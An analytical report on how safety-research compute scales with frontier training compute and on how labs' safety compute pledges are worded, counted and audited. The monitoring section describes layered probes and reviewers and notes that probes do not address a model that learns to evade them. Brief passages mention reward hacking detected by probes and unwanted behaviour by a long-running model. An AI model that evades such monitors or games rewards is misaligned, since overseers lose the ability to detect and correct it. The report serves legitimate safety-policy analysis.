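### Where increasing returns are plausible

The case for increasing returns is strongest for evaluation software, interpretability tools and hosted open models. They cost a lot to build but little to share, and they plausibly pay for themselves once they have between a few dozen and a few hundred users. Increasing returns are also plausible for groups with a handful of chips that want to study the largest open models, until they have enough chips to load one and run a decent number of experiments on it. After that, more chips mostly allow more experiments of the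 same kind.

There is little reason to expect increasing returns from most other costs. An hour of a senior researcher's supervision, like an hour on a chip, can't be used by another project once one project has used it, and experienced supervisors are what the field seems to lack most. Because pay and chips make up most of a typical team's budget, safety research as a whole could easily have constant or decreasing returns even if every shared tool is worth much more than it costs.

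Nobody seems to have measured any of this. Counts of papers, contributors and downloads show that people use a tool, but not how much time it saved them or what they would have done without it. Studies of AI research in general offer little help, since Greenblatt assumed constant returns and Whitfill and Wu set out to estimate substitution between inputs. AISI and NDIF could start by publishing the staff time they spend on their platforms and asking groups that switch, as Apollo did, how many engineer-months their old tools took each year. That would replace the 10 and the 0.3 in the break-even calculation with measurements. Measuring returns for the whole field would be much harder, because it requires a way to compare the value of different safety results.

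## Whether safety compute must grow as fast as frontier training compute

A lab that promises safety a set share of its compute will give it the right amount year after year only if safety's needs grow at the same rate as the lab's models. Let C be the compute that trains a frontier model and S the compute that a safety method needs to study that model. Then

S = k × C^β.

The exponent β (beta) determines how fast S grows with C, and k sets the level. The share S/C is proportional to C^(β − 1), so it stays constant only when β = 1. The table shows what happens when training compute rises 16-fold at a lab that initially gives safety 8 percent of its compute, assuming its total compute rises by the same factor.

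| β | Growth in the safety compute needed | Share needed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 4-fold | 2% |
| 1 | 16-fold | 8% |
| 1.25 | 32-fold | 16% |

"Need" here means the compute required to answer the same question about the new model as reliably as before. A lab may want more reliable answers because the new model could do more damage, but that is a choice of standard, and it raises S whatever the method. The amount of compute a method uses is also separate from β. A method could use more compute than training itself and still have a β of 0.5, or use a thousandth as much and have a β of 1.

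### What a fixed experiment costs on a larger model

Training a model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), and running it takes roughly two. Developers who want the best model for a given budget usually increase parameters and training text at about the same rate, so 16 times the compute produces a model with four times as many parameters, trained on four times as much text. Running that model on the same thousand questions takes four times as much compute as before, so β is 0.5. The same is true of fine-tuning it on a fixed set of examples or recording its activations on a fixed set of documents.

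Developers don't always divide extra compute this way. Some of it goes into reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, which can improve a model without making it larger. Answering the thousand questions would then take as much compute as before if the answers stayed the same length, but models trained this way tend to write out much more reasoning, and longer answers raise β. If answers become four times as long while the model becomes four times as large, the compute needed rises 16-fold and β is 1.

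### Cataloguing what is inside a model

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied sparse autoencoders, the tools that make up Gemma Scope, to one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. They explain that the compute needed to train an autoencoder grows with the number of features (the signals it learns to pick out) multiplied by the number of training steps. Their largest autoencoder had 34 million features, which they thought was probably orders of magnitude fewer than they would need to catalogue every feature in every layer. They expected such a catalogue to take more compute than training the model had.

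Gemma Scope took much less compute than training the models it studies, but this is consistent with Anthropic's project because Gemma Scope aimed for a less complete catalogue of features. It covers every layer of two Gemma 2 models, which Google trained on 8 trillion and 2 trillion tokens. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, that training took about 4.7 × 10^23 operations. Gemma Scope used about a fifth of GPT-3's training compute, which is only about an eighth of that. But Lieberum and colleagues count just over 30 million features across all 400 of their autoencoders, about as many as Anthropic put into its largest one. Giving each of the 400 that many features would multiply the compute by about 450, to more than 50 times what it took to train the models.

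Both figures are about the level of cost. To get β, we need to know how the number of features grows with the model. In a model whose depth and width grow together, each increases with the cube root of the number of parameters, N. The cost of an autoencoder for every layer is then proportional to

N^(2/3) × F × T,

where F is the number of features per layer and T is the amount of text that trains each autoencoder.

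| Assumption | β | Cost after a 16-fold rise in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Features grow only with the model's width, text stays fixed | 0.5 | 4-fold |
| Features grow with parameters, text stays fixed | 0.83 | 10-fold |
| Features and text both grow with parameters | 1.33 | 40-fold |

Templeton and colleagues found that the best use of a bigger budget was to increase both features and training steps, with features growing somewhat faster. So β for a complete catalogue is probably a little under 1.33 if larger models contain proportionally more concepts, though nobody knows whether they do.

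Larger autoencoders also left a larger share of their features unused. In Anthropic's smallest autoencoder, which had 1 million features, about 2 percent never became active in a large sample of text, compared with 65 percent in the largest, which had 34 million. The largest therefore had only about eleven times as many working features as the smallest. The researchers expected better training procedures to reduce the waste.

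Better engineering can lower the exponent itself. Gemma Scope 2 includes tools that follow a computation across several layers. A simple version that connects every layer to every later one would need compute that grows with the square of the number of layers, and according to InfoQ (2026), Google had to design special software to keep the growth linear. Even so, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* warns that tracing computations through larger models can take a great deal of compute, and suggests using tools with about 16,000 features instead of 262,000.

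Few safety questions require a complete catalogue of a model's features. In the discussion on *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, one researcher describes training an autoencoder only on chess data and getting only chess features. A team studying how a model represents deception could likewise train an autoencoder on text chosen for that question. The compute it needs would then depend more on how broad the question is than on how much the model has learned.

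### Reading neurons directly

Researchers turned to autoencoders because a network's individual neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. Several results from 2026 suggest that they gave up on neurons too early. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons can describe a model's computations about as sparsely as autoencoder features can. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata's essay for the interpretability company Goodfire, counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that roughly 90 percent of these "neuron poles" in one open model have one main function. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), work from Anthropic's fellowship, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the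 cases sampled.

If neurons are good enough, a team doesn't have to train a dictionary. It still has to record activations, which has a β of 0.5 on a fixed set of documents, and work out what each neuron does. The number of neurons grows roughly with N^(2/3), so if describing one takes a fixed amount of compute, describing all of them has a β of about 0.33. AI agents can write the descriptions. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) gave agents' descriptions to a judge model, which predicted with 95 percent accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a given passage, as opposed to random text.

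They also found that removing the weakest 92.2 percent of the activations they examined made the model's predictions only 2.9 percent worse. That result alone had no bearing on β because it came from one model, but *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) ran a similar test on 23 open models. To stay within the same 2.9 percent, larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total. The last two columns below give exponents calculated from the reported counts, first for models trained on the same amount of text and then for models whose training text grew with their size.

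| Model family | Growth in parameters | Growth in neurons needed per token | β, same text | β, text grows with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 100-fold | 20.5-fold | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3 | 23-fold | 6.1-fold | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| OLMo | 7-fold | 2.3-fold | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Granite | 4-fold | 1.4-fold | 0.24 | 0.12 |

All of these exponents are well below 1, but they only describe how fast the number of neurons to examine grows. The compute needed also depends on the analysis. Checking every pair of neurons for a connection doubles the exponents, which puts Gemma's between 0.66 and 1.31. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 420 times as many pairs to check as the smallest.

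Some quality is also lost. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons detect harmful text better than a keyword search does, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. And as *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out, nobody outside the labs knows whether the Goodfire techniques apply to models with unpublished designs, although at least some of the work probably transfers. The neuron results have weakened the argument that interpretability needs a constant share of compute. That argument was stronger before 2026, when the main way to understand a large model relied on dictionaries that might have to grow faster than the model did.

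### Evaluations, oversight experiments and safety training

Nobody appears to have published a measured β for any of these, so the estimates here come from how the work is done.

A fixed evaluation has the baseline β of 0.5, but evaluations rarely stay fixed. OpenAI built a model to work on its own for very long periods, and during limited internal use it showed unwanted behaviour that existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests, according to a statement that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*. Tests of long-running agents must also be long. If a model becomes four times as large and the tasks ten times as long, the tests need 40 times as much compute while training compute rises 16-fold, so β is 1.33.

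Testing for rare failures can raise the exponent further. To be 95 percent confident that a model misbehaves in fewer than one case in a thousand, a tester needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. Suppose that people use the new model 16 times as much and the lab wants no more incidents than before. The acceptable failure rate is then 16 times lower, so the lab needs 16 times as many trials, each on a model that takes four times as much compute to run. Total testing compute rises 64-fold, which gives a β of 1.5.

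Testers can avoid much of this by looking where failures are likely. OpenAI has published a method called LASER that uses simple classifiers and reasoning models to pick out the conversations most worth evaluating. Targeted sampling finds failures with fewer tests, but it's less useful for showing that none exist, because the untested cases may include a kind of failure that nobody thought to look for.

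Oversight experiments such as debate have a β of 0.5 if researchers run a fixed number of debates between copies of the newest model. Researchers need models of several sizes to test how well a weak judge performs as the debaters get stronger, but this barely changes the calculation. If each model takes a quarter as much compute to run as the next larger one, the whole series takes at most a third more compute than the largest model alone.

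Safety fine-tuning of a finished model on a fixed number of examples has a β of 0.5, but labs increasingly build safety into the main training run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes applying the company's core alignment techniques across more stages of reinforcement learning for its most capable models. These techniques include better reward models and training to make models more honest about what they have done. If such techniques take up a constant fraction of every run, β is 1 by definition. While a lab is extending them to new stages, the compute they use grows faster than the compute for the whole run. These growth rates apply to using a technique on frontier models, and researchers can often develop the technique on smaller ones.

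### How far findings from small models carry over

If findings from a small model held for every larger one, researchers could keep using the small model indefinitely, and β would be zero. At the opposite extreme, they could trust only experiments on the frontier model itself. In an intermediate case, findings carry over reliably to models trained with up to a thousand times as much compute, but no further. An experiment that trains its own test model then needs only a thousandth of the compute of a frontier run, but that compute must grow in proportion to the frontier run's, so β is 1. Whether safety needs a constant share of compute therefore depends less on how small the test model can be than on whether it can stay that size as frontier models grow.

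Sparse autoencoders are a good example of a method that carried over from small models to large ones. Anthropic first used them to find readable features in a one-layer model. A major worry then was that the method would not work on large models, but eight months later Templeton and colleagues reported that it worked on Claude 3 Sonnet. They also used small runs to choose learning rates (the size of each adjustment in training) for their larger autoencoders, by measuring how the best rate changed with the compute budget and extending the trend. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes the same approach at OpenAI, on a series of models up to GPT-4. In image recognition, Cammarata trained versions of one network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly readable, though the smaller ones used coarser concepts.

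Anthropic's work on the one-layer model also produced a finding that seems not to apply well to modern models. *Towards Monosemanticity* describes single neurons in that model that were active in many unrelated contexts, and the median neuron scored zero out of 14 for interpretability. Much of the field concluded that neurons were the wrong thing to study. Neurons in modern models look far more readable to Cammarata, who also has better tools, so model size may not be the main reason for the change.

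The unused features are a clearer failure. They made up 2 percent of the features in the smallest autoencoder, 35 percent in the middle one, and most of the features in the largest. A researcher who had tested only the smallest would hardly have thought the problem worth fixing and would have had no reason to expect it to grow this much. Testing the middle one as well would have shown that it was growing.

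These cases suggest that measurements at several sizes predict the result at the next size up fairly well, but that a single small-scale result is a poor guide. OpenAI's actions in August 2026 are consistent with this. It put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold and used smaller-scale training to study behaviour and test its safeguards before going ahead. It also required close monitoring of the training itself.

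### The running cost of monitoring

The compute needed for monitoring depends on how much AI systems do, so training compute is only an indirect guide to it. In the August post, OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the inference compute of the work it covers, with large differences between workloads. At the time, monitoring covered all reinforcement learning and evaluations that gave tools to models at least as capable as OpenAI's Sol model, and any use of the stronger Astra with tools. *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company won't bill customers for the extra compute.

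If monitoring adds 20 percent to the compute used by the workloads it covers, a lab that spends a quarter of its compute on those workloads would need another 5 percent for monitoring, as much as Gan's starting split gives to all safety research. At the same overhead, monitoring compute grows 16-fold if monitored use does, and 48-fold if coverage also expands from a third of the lab's inference to all of it. Reinforcement learning ties monitoring directly to training compute, because the model produces huge amounts of text during training and OpenAI's monitors check it.

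The overhead need not stay at 20 percent. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system in layers. Probes, which are simple detectors that read a model's activations, come first, followed by a reviewing model and then by agents that investigate. For a system with two stages after the probes,

overhead = c₀ + p₁c₁ + p₂c₂,

where c₀ is the relative cost of the probes, p₁ and p₂ are the fractions of activity that reach the later stages, and c₁ and c₂ are what those stages cost compared with the activity they check. With invented numbers, probes might cost 1 percent, a reviewer might check a tenth of the activity at the same cost as the original work, and an investigator might check a hundredth of it at nine times the cost. That makes 1 + 10 + 9 = 20 percent. Halving the fractions sent to the later stages would cut the overhead to 10.5 percent, so research on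 better probes can pay for itself in chips.

The first layer uses relatively less compute as models grow. A basic probe's compute rises with the width of the model, so when the model has four times the parameters, the probe's compute relative to the model's falls to about 40 percent of what it was. Whether the reviewer must grow with the model matters more. If reviewing makes up all of a 20 percent overhead, and a reviewer of the same size can still check a model that takes four times as much compute to run, the overhead falls to 5 percent. If the reviewer has to be as capable as the model it checks, the overhead stays at 20 percent. Oversight research tries to let weaker reviewers check stronger models, and how far it succeeds largely determines the β of monitoring.

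Probes are not yet sufficient on their own. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a monthly review of research, describes them as a practical part of labs' defences that gives good protection for the resources they use. But the two systems it covers are designed to detect people misusing a model, and neither addresses a model that learns during training to evade the probe. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) goes somewhat further, with probes that detect models getting high scores without doing the intended task. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the result.

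### Which safety work needs a constant share

A lab's safety work mixes methods with different exponents (β). Suppose 50 percent of the compute in the 8 percent share goes to work on small models, with a β of 0, 30 percent to fixed experiments on the newest model, with a β of 0.5, and 20 percent to work with a β of 1.

| | At the start | After a 16-fold rise in training compute | After a second 16-fold rise |
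|---|---|---|---|
| Small models (β = 0) | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Fixed experiments on the newest model (β = 0.5) | 30 | 120 | 480 |
| Proportional work (β = 1) | 20 | 320 | 5,120 |
| Total | 100 | 490 | 5,650 |
| Share of the lab's compute | 8% | 2.4% | 1.8% |

The share falls quickly at first and then levels off near 1.6 percent, the share that the proportional work took at the start. In the long run, only that work justifies a constant share. If some of the work has a β above 1, the share eventually rises again.

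Compute must grow in proportion to frontier training compute for monitoring with reviewers that must keep pace with the models they check, for safety training that takes a fixed fraction of each run, and for experiments whose test models must stay within a fixed distance of the frontier. Theory and most studies of how training methods go wrong don't need compute to grow that fast, and interpreting neurons probably doesn't either. Complete feature catalogues and tests for very rare failures may need compute to grow faster than training compute, though a lab can choose narrower questions instead.

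The case for proportional growth is therefore stronger for applying safeguards than for most safety research. Even for monitoring, the evidence is one company's estimate at one date, which gives a level but not the exponent β. If OpenAI published the same overhead figure for each new model, along with the size of its reviewers, outsiders could begin to estimate β.

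## What a pledge of a share of compute promises and how it is counted

A lab that pledges a share of its compute to safety research has to specify the percentage, the total it applies to, the period, what counts as safety work, who decides which projects get the chips, and who checks the result. In a complete pledge, a lab might promise that in every quarter until 2030, 10 percent of all the chip-hours it uses will go to research meant mainly to reduce harm from AI, that the head of safety will choose the projects, and that an outside auditor will publish the result. If the lab changed "all the chip-hours" to "the chip-hours used for research", or "research" to "research and monitoring", the same 10 percent could provide a very different amount of compute for safety research.

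The choice of total matters most at a lab that is growing fast. Gan points out that a constant share of a growing stock also grows. Compute doubles every six months in his scenario, so a 5 percent share is twice as much compute after half a year. A share of the compute a lab holds on one day is a fixed amount, so it becomes a smaller part of the total as the lab grows.

### OpenAI's promise of July 2023

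In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than all humans combined. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike led it. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

The words "secured to date" fix the total at what OpenAI had in July 2023, though "secured" might include chips it had ordered but not yet received. The wording doesn't specify how to spread the compute over the four years. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, quotes a person familiar with the team who said the team was never told. The promise could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent a year for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

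The table compares these readings, using an invented growth rate in which the company's total compute triples every year. One hundred units is the work that the July 2023 chips could do in a year.

| Reading | Units over four years | Share of the company's compute in year 1 | Share in year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the July 2023 total every year | 80 | 20% | 0.7% |
| 5% of the July 2023 total every year | 20 | 5% | 0.2% |
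| 1% for three years, then 17% | 20 | 1% | 0.6% |
| 20% of whatever the company has that year | 800 | 20% | 20% |

OpenAI's wording rules out the reading in the last row, but many people probably understood the promise that way, and the headline of Kahn's article shortens it to "20% of its computing power". Under that reading, the pledge would come to forty times as much compute as 5 percent a year of the July 2023 total.

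Timing matters even when the total is the same. In Gan's model, safety knowledge reduces the danger from every later AI model, so compute spent on safety early gives more protection than the same amount spent late. By that reasoning, the plan that leaves 17 of the 20 units for the final year would be the worst of the three.

### What the Superalignment team received

OpenAI disbanded the team, which had about 25 people left, in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike resigned. Kahn spoke to about six people familiar with the team's work, and all said the team never got close to 20 percent of the July 2023 compute. The team had to rely on the company's ordinary compute budget, which managers revise every quarter. Between revisions it could ask for extra capacity, known inside OpenAI as "flex" compute, but these sources said senior managers routinely rejected its requests.

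Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, told the team about the refusals. Others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. Despite the promise, then, the decision still lay with managers who had to find chips for everything else. Kahn's sources said that Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough influence in the company to argue successfully for its compute. A team with a claim to a fixed amount shouldn't need an influential leader to get it.

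Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. They agreed on the main point but disagreed about when the shortage began. Five said that access to compute got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, while another said that the team had been short of compute from the start. Leike also wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment.

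In 2026 the New Yorker reported that the team got 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's compute, on the company's oldest hardware, which does less work per chip-hour. To compare this with the promise, we have to convert it to a share of the July 2023 total. If OpenAI's compute was tripling every year, it had grown about 2.5-fold by the time the team closed, so 1 to 2 percent of the new total was 2.5 to 5 percent of the old one. That is far below 20 percent a year, but the top of the range would just about satisfy the promise if it meant 5 percent a year. If most of the compute was due in the fourth year, OpenAI could not have broken its promise by May 2024, because the four years end in July 2027.

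OpenAI says it never promised the compute to one team alone. In a 2024 letter, it described a commitment of at least 20 percent of its compute to AI safety work across the company over several years, and said it was keeping that commitment. Altman repeated this in public. Critics replied that OpenAI had announced the team and the compute together.

The announcement doesn't completely support either side. In it, OpenAI committed the compute to the problem of controlling superintelligence, which is broader than one team's work but much narrower than AI safety as a whole. Under that reading, work on the problem by other OpenAI staff would count toward the pledge, but routine checks on ChatGPT would not.

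If all safety work counts, growth in OpenAI's total compute makes the promise easy to keep. Suppose that total triples each year after the July 2023 promise, and monitoring takes 5 percent of it three years later. Monitoring alone would then use more compute than OpenAI's entire July 2023 stock, and nearly seven times the promised fifth.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a breakdown that would settle the matter. The evidence is fairly strong that Superalignment got much less compute than its members and most outsiders had understood from the announcement. Outsiders can't determine whether OpenAI has kept the promise as the company now describes it, because the promise didn't provide for anyone to check it.

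### Anthropic's 6 percent

Anthropic has published a measurement rather than a pledge. It estimated that safety work took about 6 percent of its research and development compute in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, EconoTimes reports. The company chose to track compute partly because compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, according to a passage quoted by Wheatley (2026) in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. Anthropic added that this verifiability could make compute an important lever if labs agree to slow down.

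The 6 percent figure is a share of research and development compute, which excludes the chips that serve customers. Two of Anthropic's counting rules lower the figure. Anthropic counted work with mixed purposes as capability research, and it didn't count safeguard classifiers, the models that screen for misuse of Claude, at all. The share of compute that served safety in some way was therefore more than 6 percent, but the figure doesn't show how much more.

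Reports conflict on what a second figure, about 12 percent, measures. EconoTimes presents it as the share of research and development compute that AI-driven work used, in which case it is unrelated to safety's share. In the other version, safety took about 12 percent of the compute used by AI-led work, twice its share overall. If that version is right and AI-led work used a quarter of research and development compute, safety had about 4 percent of the rest. Measured by compute, AI would then have led half of safety research but only 23 percent of capability research, which would be encouraging for anyone planning to automate safety research.

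A share measured over a single week can shift with the timing of other work. If a large training run ended and research and development compute fell by a quarter the following week, safety's share would rise from 6 to 8 percent without any extra safety experiments. The share also measures spending on compute rather than effort, as Anthropic cautions, so a pledge to reach a certain share could lead a lab to choose safety projects because they use a lot of compute.

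The company plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. The evaluators would monitor figures like these, and their reports would be considerably better than the company's own snapshot.

### Several safety shares from the same records

Dean and Larsen give a sample disclosure for an imaginary lab. Capability research takes 64 percent of the lab's compute and other research takes 4 percent. Serving customers takes 21 percent, including 2 percent for conversations that the lab later trains on. Safeguard classifiers take 4 percent, and the remaining 7 percent is idle.

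The next table counts all research outside the capability category as safety research, which is generous because it may include minor product work. The last row also counts 8 of the 64 points of capability research, on the assumption that they serve safety too.

| Work that counts as safety | Total | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|
| Research outside the capability category | All compute | 4% |
| The same research | Research and development compute | 6% |
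| The same research and safeguard classifiers | All compute | 8% |
| The same research, safeguard classifiers and mixed work | All compute | 16% |

The lab could truthfully announce any of these figures, from 4 to 16 percent, without changing how it uses its compute. The second row uses nearly the same rules as Anthropic's estimate and gives about the same result. If Anthropic's compute was divided roughly like the sample lab's, its 6 percent was about 4 percent of its total compute.

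The rule for counting mixed work changes the total most, because capability research is so much larger than safety research. Counting an eighth of capability research as safety research doubles a safety total that already includes the safeguards.

### How outsiders could verify the split

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the development of AI, wants every frontier lab to publish its compute split and have auditors confirm it. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) writes that auditors must confirm both that the compute they can see follows the lab's stated split and that the lab isn't using other compute they can't see. Hidden compute can make a safety share look larger than it is. If the sample lab hid a third of its chips, all of them doing capability research, its 4 percent safety share would appear as 6 percent.

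In Dean and Larsen's procedure, the lab first logs every job that runs on its chips. For a research job, the log records the owner, the type of chip, the time, and the code and data used. It also records any AI agents the job started, so an auditor can follow a chain of work that no person launched directly. A log entry for monitoring identifies the work being monitored.

The lab then converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and estimates how much of its compute was idle. AI systems and staff sort the jobs into capability work and everything else. About every two weeks, the lab publishes the totals, its methods, the conversion rates between chips and an estimate of its error. A third-party auditor verifies the disclosure.

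The lab would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that it had not classified as capability research, chosen so that projects using more compute are more likely to appear. If a tenth of the compute used by projects outside the capability category actually went to capability research, the sample would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one misclassified project. If only a fiftieth did, the chance would be 45 percent. Readers would still have to recognise the misclassified project from the lab's description.

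Labs could also cheat in ways that wouldn't show up in the logs, for example by having another company do the research. Dean and Larsen therefore want false reports to carry legal liability, perhaps by including the disclosures in companies' financial statements. They concede that the basic procedure isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown when companies have strong reasons to get around it, but argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent.

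That would be good enough to tell whether capability research had fallen from two-thirds of a lab's compute to a fifth. Checking a small safety share is harder, because an error of six percentage points of total compute would be larger than the sample lab's entire 4 percent safety share.

### Where capability work begins

Auditors can measure chip-hours with some confidence, and a cloud provider can tell whether a job trains a model or runs one. Gan notes that it is harder to distinguish safety research from capability research. Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capabilities as capability work, even if it also improves safety.

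Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a more detailed definition of capability work. They want it to pass three tests: cutting the compute for this work should slow AI progress substantially, the slowdown should hold even if companies relabel their projects, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify a given project. They would rather count a harmless project as capability work than let capability research pass as something else. Projects that use very little compute can go in either category because they barely affect the total.

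Some examples show how much such rules decide:

- **Honesty training.** Training a model to report truthfully on what it has done makes it easier to oversee. It also makes the model a better product, because customers waste less time on work it only pretended to finish. Under Dean and Larsen's rule, this is capability work.
- **Tests of dangerous abilities.** A lab might write a hundred tasks to find out whether its model can do AI research alone. Running the tests is safety work, but the lab could later use the same tasks to train the next model. An auditor would have to know what happened to them afterwards.
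- **Customers' conversations.** Answering a customer is ordinary business until the lab trains on the exchange. Dean and Larsen then add the compute to the capability total, which is why the sample lab's total is 66 percent and not 64.

Under the strict rule, labs that build safety into their main training runs, as OpenAI does with its alignment techniques, would get no credit for that work, while a lab studying a method that never improved a product would get full credit. But a looser rule would be easy to exploit, because almost any training that makes a model follow instructions better could arguably be counted as safety work, and a lab with a target to meet would often count it.

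The strict rule also suits a limit on capability research better than a pledge of compute to safety. Westover and Sheffield point out that the simplest definition that passes their tests would count everything an AI company does as capability work. They reject it partly because they want companies to be free to spend the remaining compute on safety. If sorting proves too difficult, they would consider ending the exemption for narrow safety work. A limit on capability research would still work after that change, but no work would count toward a safety pledge.

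### Publishing the work instead of sorting it

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes a rule that would avoid most of the sorting of safety research from capability research. The government would require labs either to spend a minimum share of compute on safety research and publish the results and code, or to donate that compute to outside safety nonprofits. A lab that used this compute for capability research would pay the full cost and share the benefit with every competitor, so it would have little reason to do so. Auditors would mainly check that the lab had published the work.

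Requiring publication discourages some of the most relevant safety research, because a lab won't want to run experiments on its production code if it then has to release the code. The proposal allows exceptions for code that would reveal a model's design, and lets researchers ask auditors for permission to withhold more. The share would start at about 5 percent of compute, low enough to do no great harm if labs spent all of it on capabilities, and rise to perhaps 25 percent once the rules were producing safety research.

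Publication weakens the incentive to misuse safety compute but doesn't stop real safety research from improving capabilities. In its projections, the AI Futures Project assumes a lab gives 70 percent of its compute to customers, 25 percent to published safety research and 5 percent to capability research. It also assumes the safety research advances capabilities as much as spending another 5 percent of the lab's compute on capability research would. Half of the lab's effective effort on capabilities would then come from its safety compute.

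### Targets and the reasons for them

In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and co-authors called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, arguing that safety research was lagging. Their target is a share of money, so a lab can meet it by spending on salaries as well as chips. That is an advantage over a compute pledge if safety teams are short of people. The target also covers more than safety research, because it includes ethical use.

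If we apply the target to compute anyway, a third of the sample lab's research and development compute is 23 percent of all its compute, close to the 25 percent that the AI Futures Project suggests. A lab can also reach a third by reducing its total research and development compute. Dean and Larsen would cap capability research, and estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (very rapid progress driven by AI that improves AI) by a year. In their example, a lab cuts capability work to 20 percent of its compute, and other research rises to 11 percent. Most of the freed chips go to customers, so research and development shrinks overall and the 11 percent makes up 37 percent of it.

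The most specific target comes from a LessWrong post, *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026). It asks labs to devote 25 percent of their compute to safety by the time their models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and a larger share after that. ptd bases the percentage on nuclear power, where safety often accounts for at least 20 to 30 percent of a plant's capital cost.

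The 205-point figure seems to come from comparing disasters. ptd estimates the damage from the Chernobyl accident at $700 billion and the damage from the worst AI attack so far at $3–6 billion. The strongest public model at the time scored 169, and ptd assumes that danger doubles with every five points. Getting from $3–6 billion to $700 billion takes 6.9 to 7.9 doublings, which puts an AI disaster on the scale of Chernobyl at 203 to 208 points.

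ptd admits that the assumption about doubling is heavily simplified. The nuclear comparison has another problem, which is that a plant's safety budget mostly pays for equipment that protects that plant. The closest equivalent at an AI lab is monitoring and safeguards, which Anthropic's 6 percent leaves out. A lab could accept the reasoning behind the 25 percent and still put most of it into running safeguards, with little left for research. ptd considers the target far too low in any case and values it mainly as a precedent, because companies might actually agree to it.

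None of these proposals derives its percentage from an estimate of what safety research could do with the compute. That may not matter much. In Gan's comparison, constant shares chosen before anyone knows how well safety research works do only slightly worse than shares chosen afterwards, provided that safety work doesn't also advance capabilities. If it does, a lab needs to know by how much before it can tell what it would give up by committing to a given share. Counting all mixed work as capability research doesn't measure that effect, so auditors would have to estimate it project by project.

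## How a fixed share changes the value of one more chip or researcher

If a lab gives its safety team a fixed share of its compute, the team gets more chips as the lab's total grows. If the team grows more slowly than its compute, each researcher has more compute to use. An extra chip then adds less to the team's output than it used to, and an extra researcher adds more.

### Two years of growth

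Suppose a lab's compute doubles every six months, and its safety team gets a constant share of that compute while its headcount grows by half each year. After two years, the team has 16 times as much compute and 2.25 times as many researchers, so each researcher has 7.1 times as much compute. These ratios are the same whether the share is 5 percent or 20 percent.

The table puts this growth into the CES function, with the weight on compute (a) at 0.45. All values are relative to the start.

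| σ | Output | Value of one more chip | Value of one more researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.9 times | 66% | 1.75 times |
| 1 | 5.4 times | 34% | 2.4 times |
| 0.5 | 3.7 times | 5% | 2.7 times |

At σ = 1, output is 16^0.45 × 2.25^0.55 = 5.44. Each input's marginal product changes in proportion to output per unit of that input, by a factor of 5.44/16 = 0.34 for compute and 5.44/2.25 = 2.42 for researchers. At σ = 0.5, output is 3.67 and the marginal products change in proportion to the square of output per unit, by a factor of (3.67/16)² = 0.05 for compute and (3.67/2.25)² = 2.7 for researchers.

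With σ at 0.5, the team already produces 90 percent of what its staff could produce with unlimited compute. If the lab took back half the team's chips, output would fall by only 9 percent, compared with 27 percent at σ = 1.

If a is instead 0.2, which is probably closer to the truth for safety research, and σ = 0.5, the value of one more chip falls to 3 percent of its starting level. The value of one more researcher rises only 1.5-fold, because people were already the main limit on output.

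Gan uses a six-month doubling time as an illustration and notes that Anthropic's quarterly spending on compute and infrastructure did grow at that rate, quadrupling from $1.39 billion to $5.56 billion in the year to mid-2026. Growth this fast may not last. Epoch AI estimates that the leading labs together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that their use has been growing faster than the world's supply. Once they hold most of that supply, their compute can't grow much faster than chip production.

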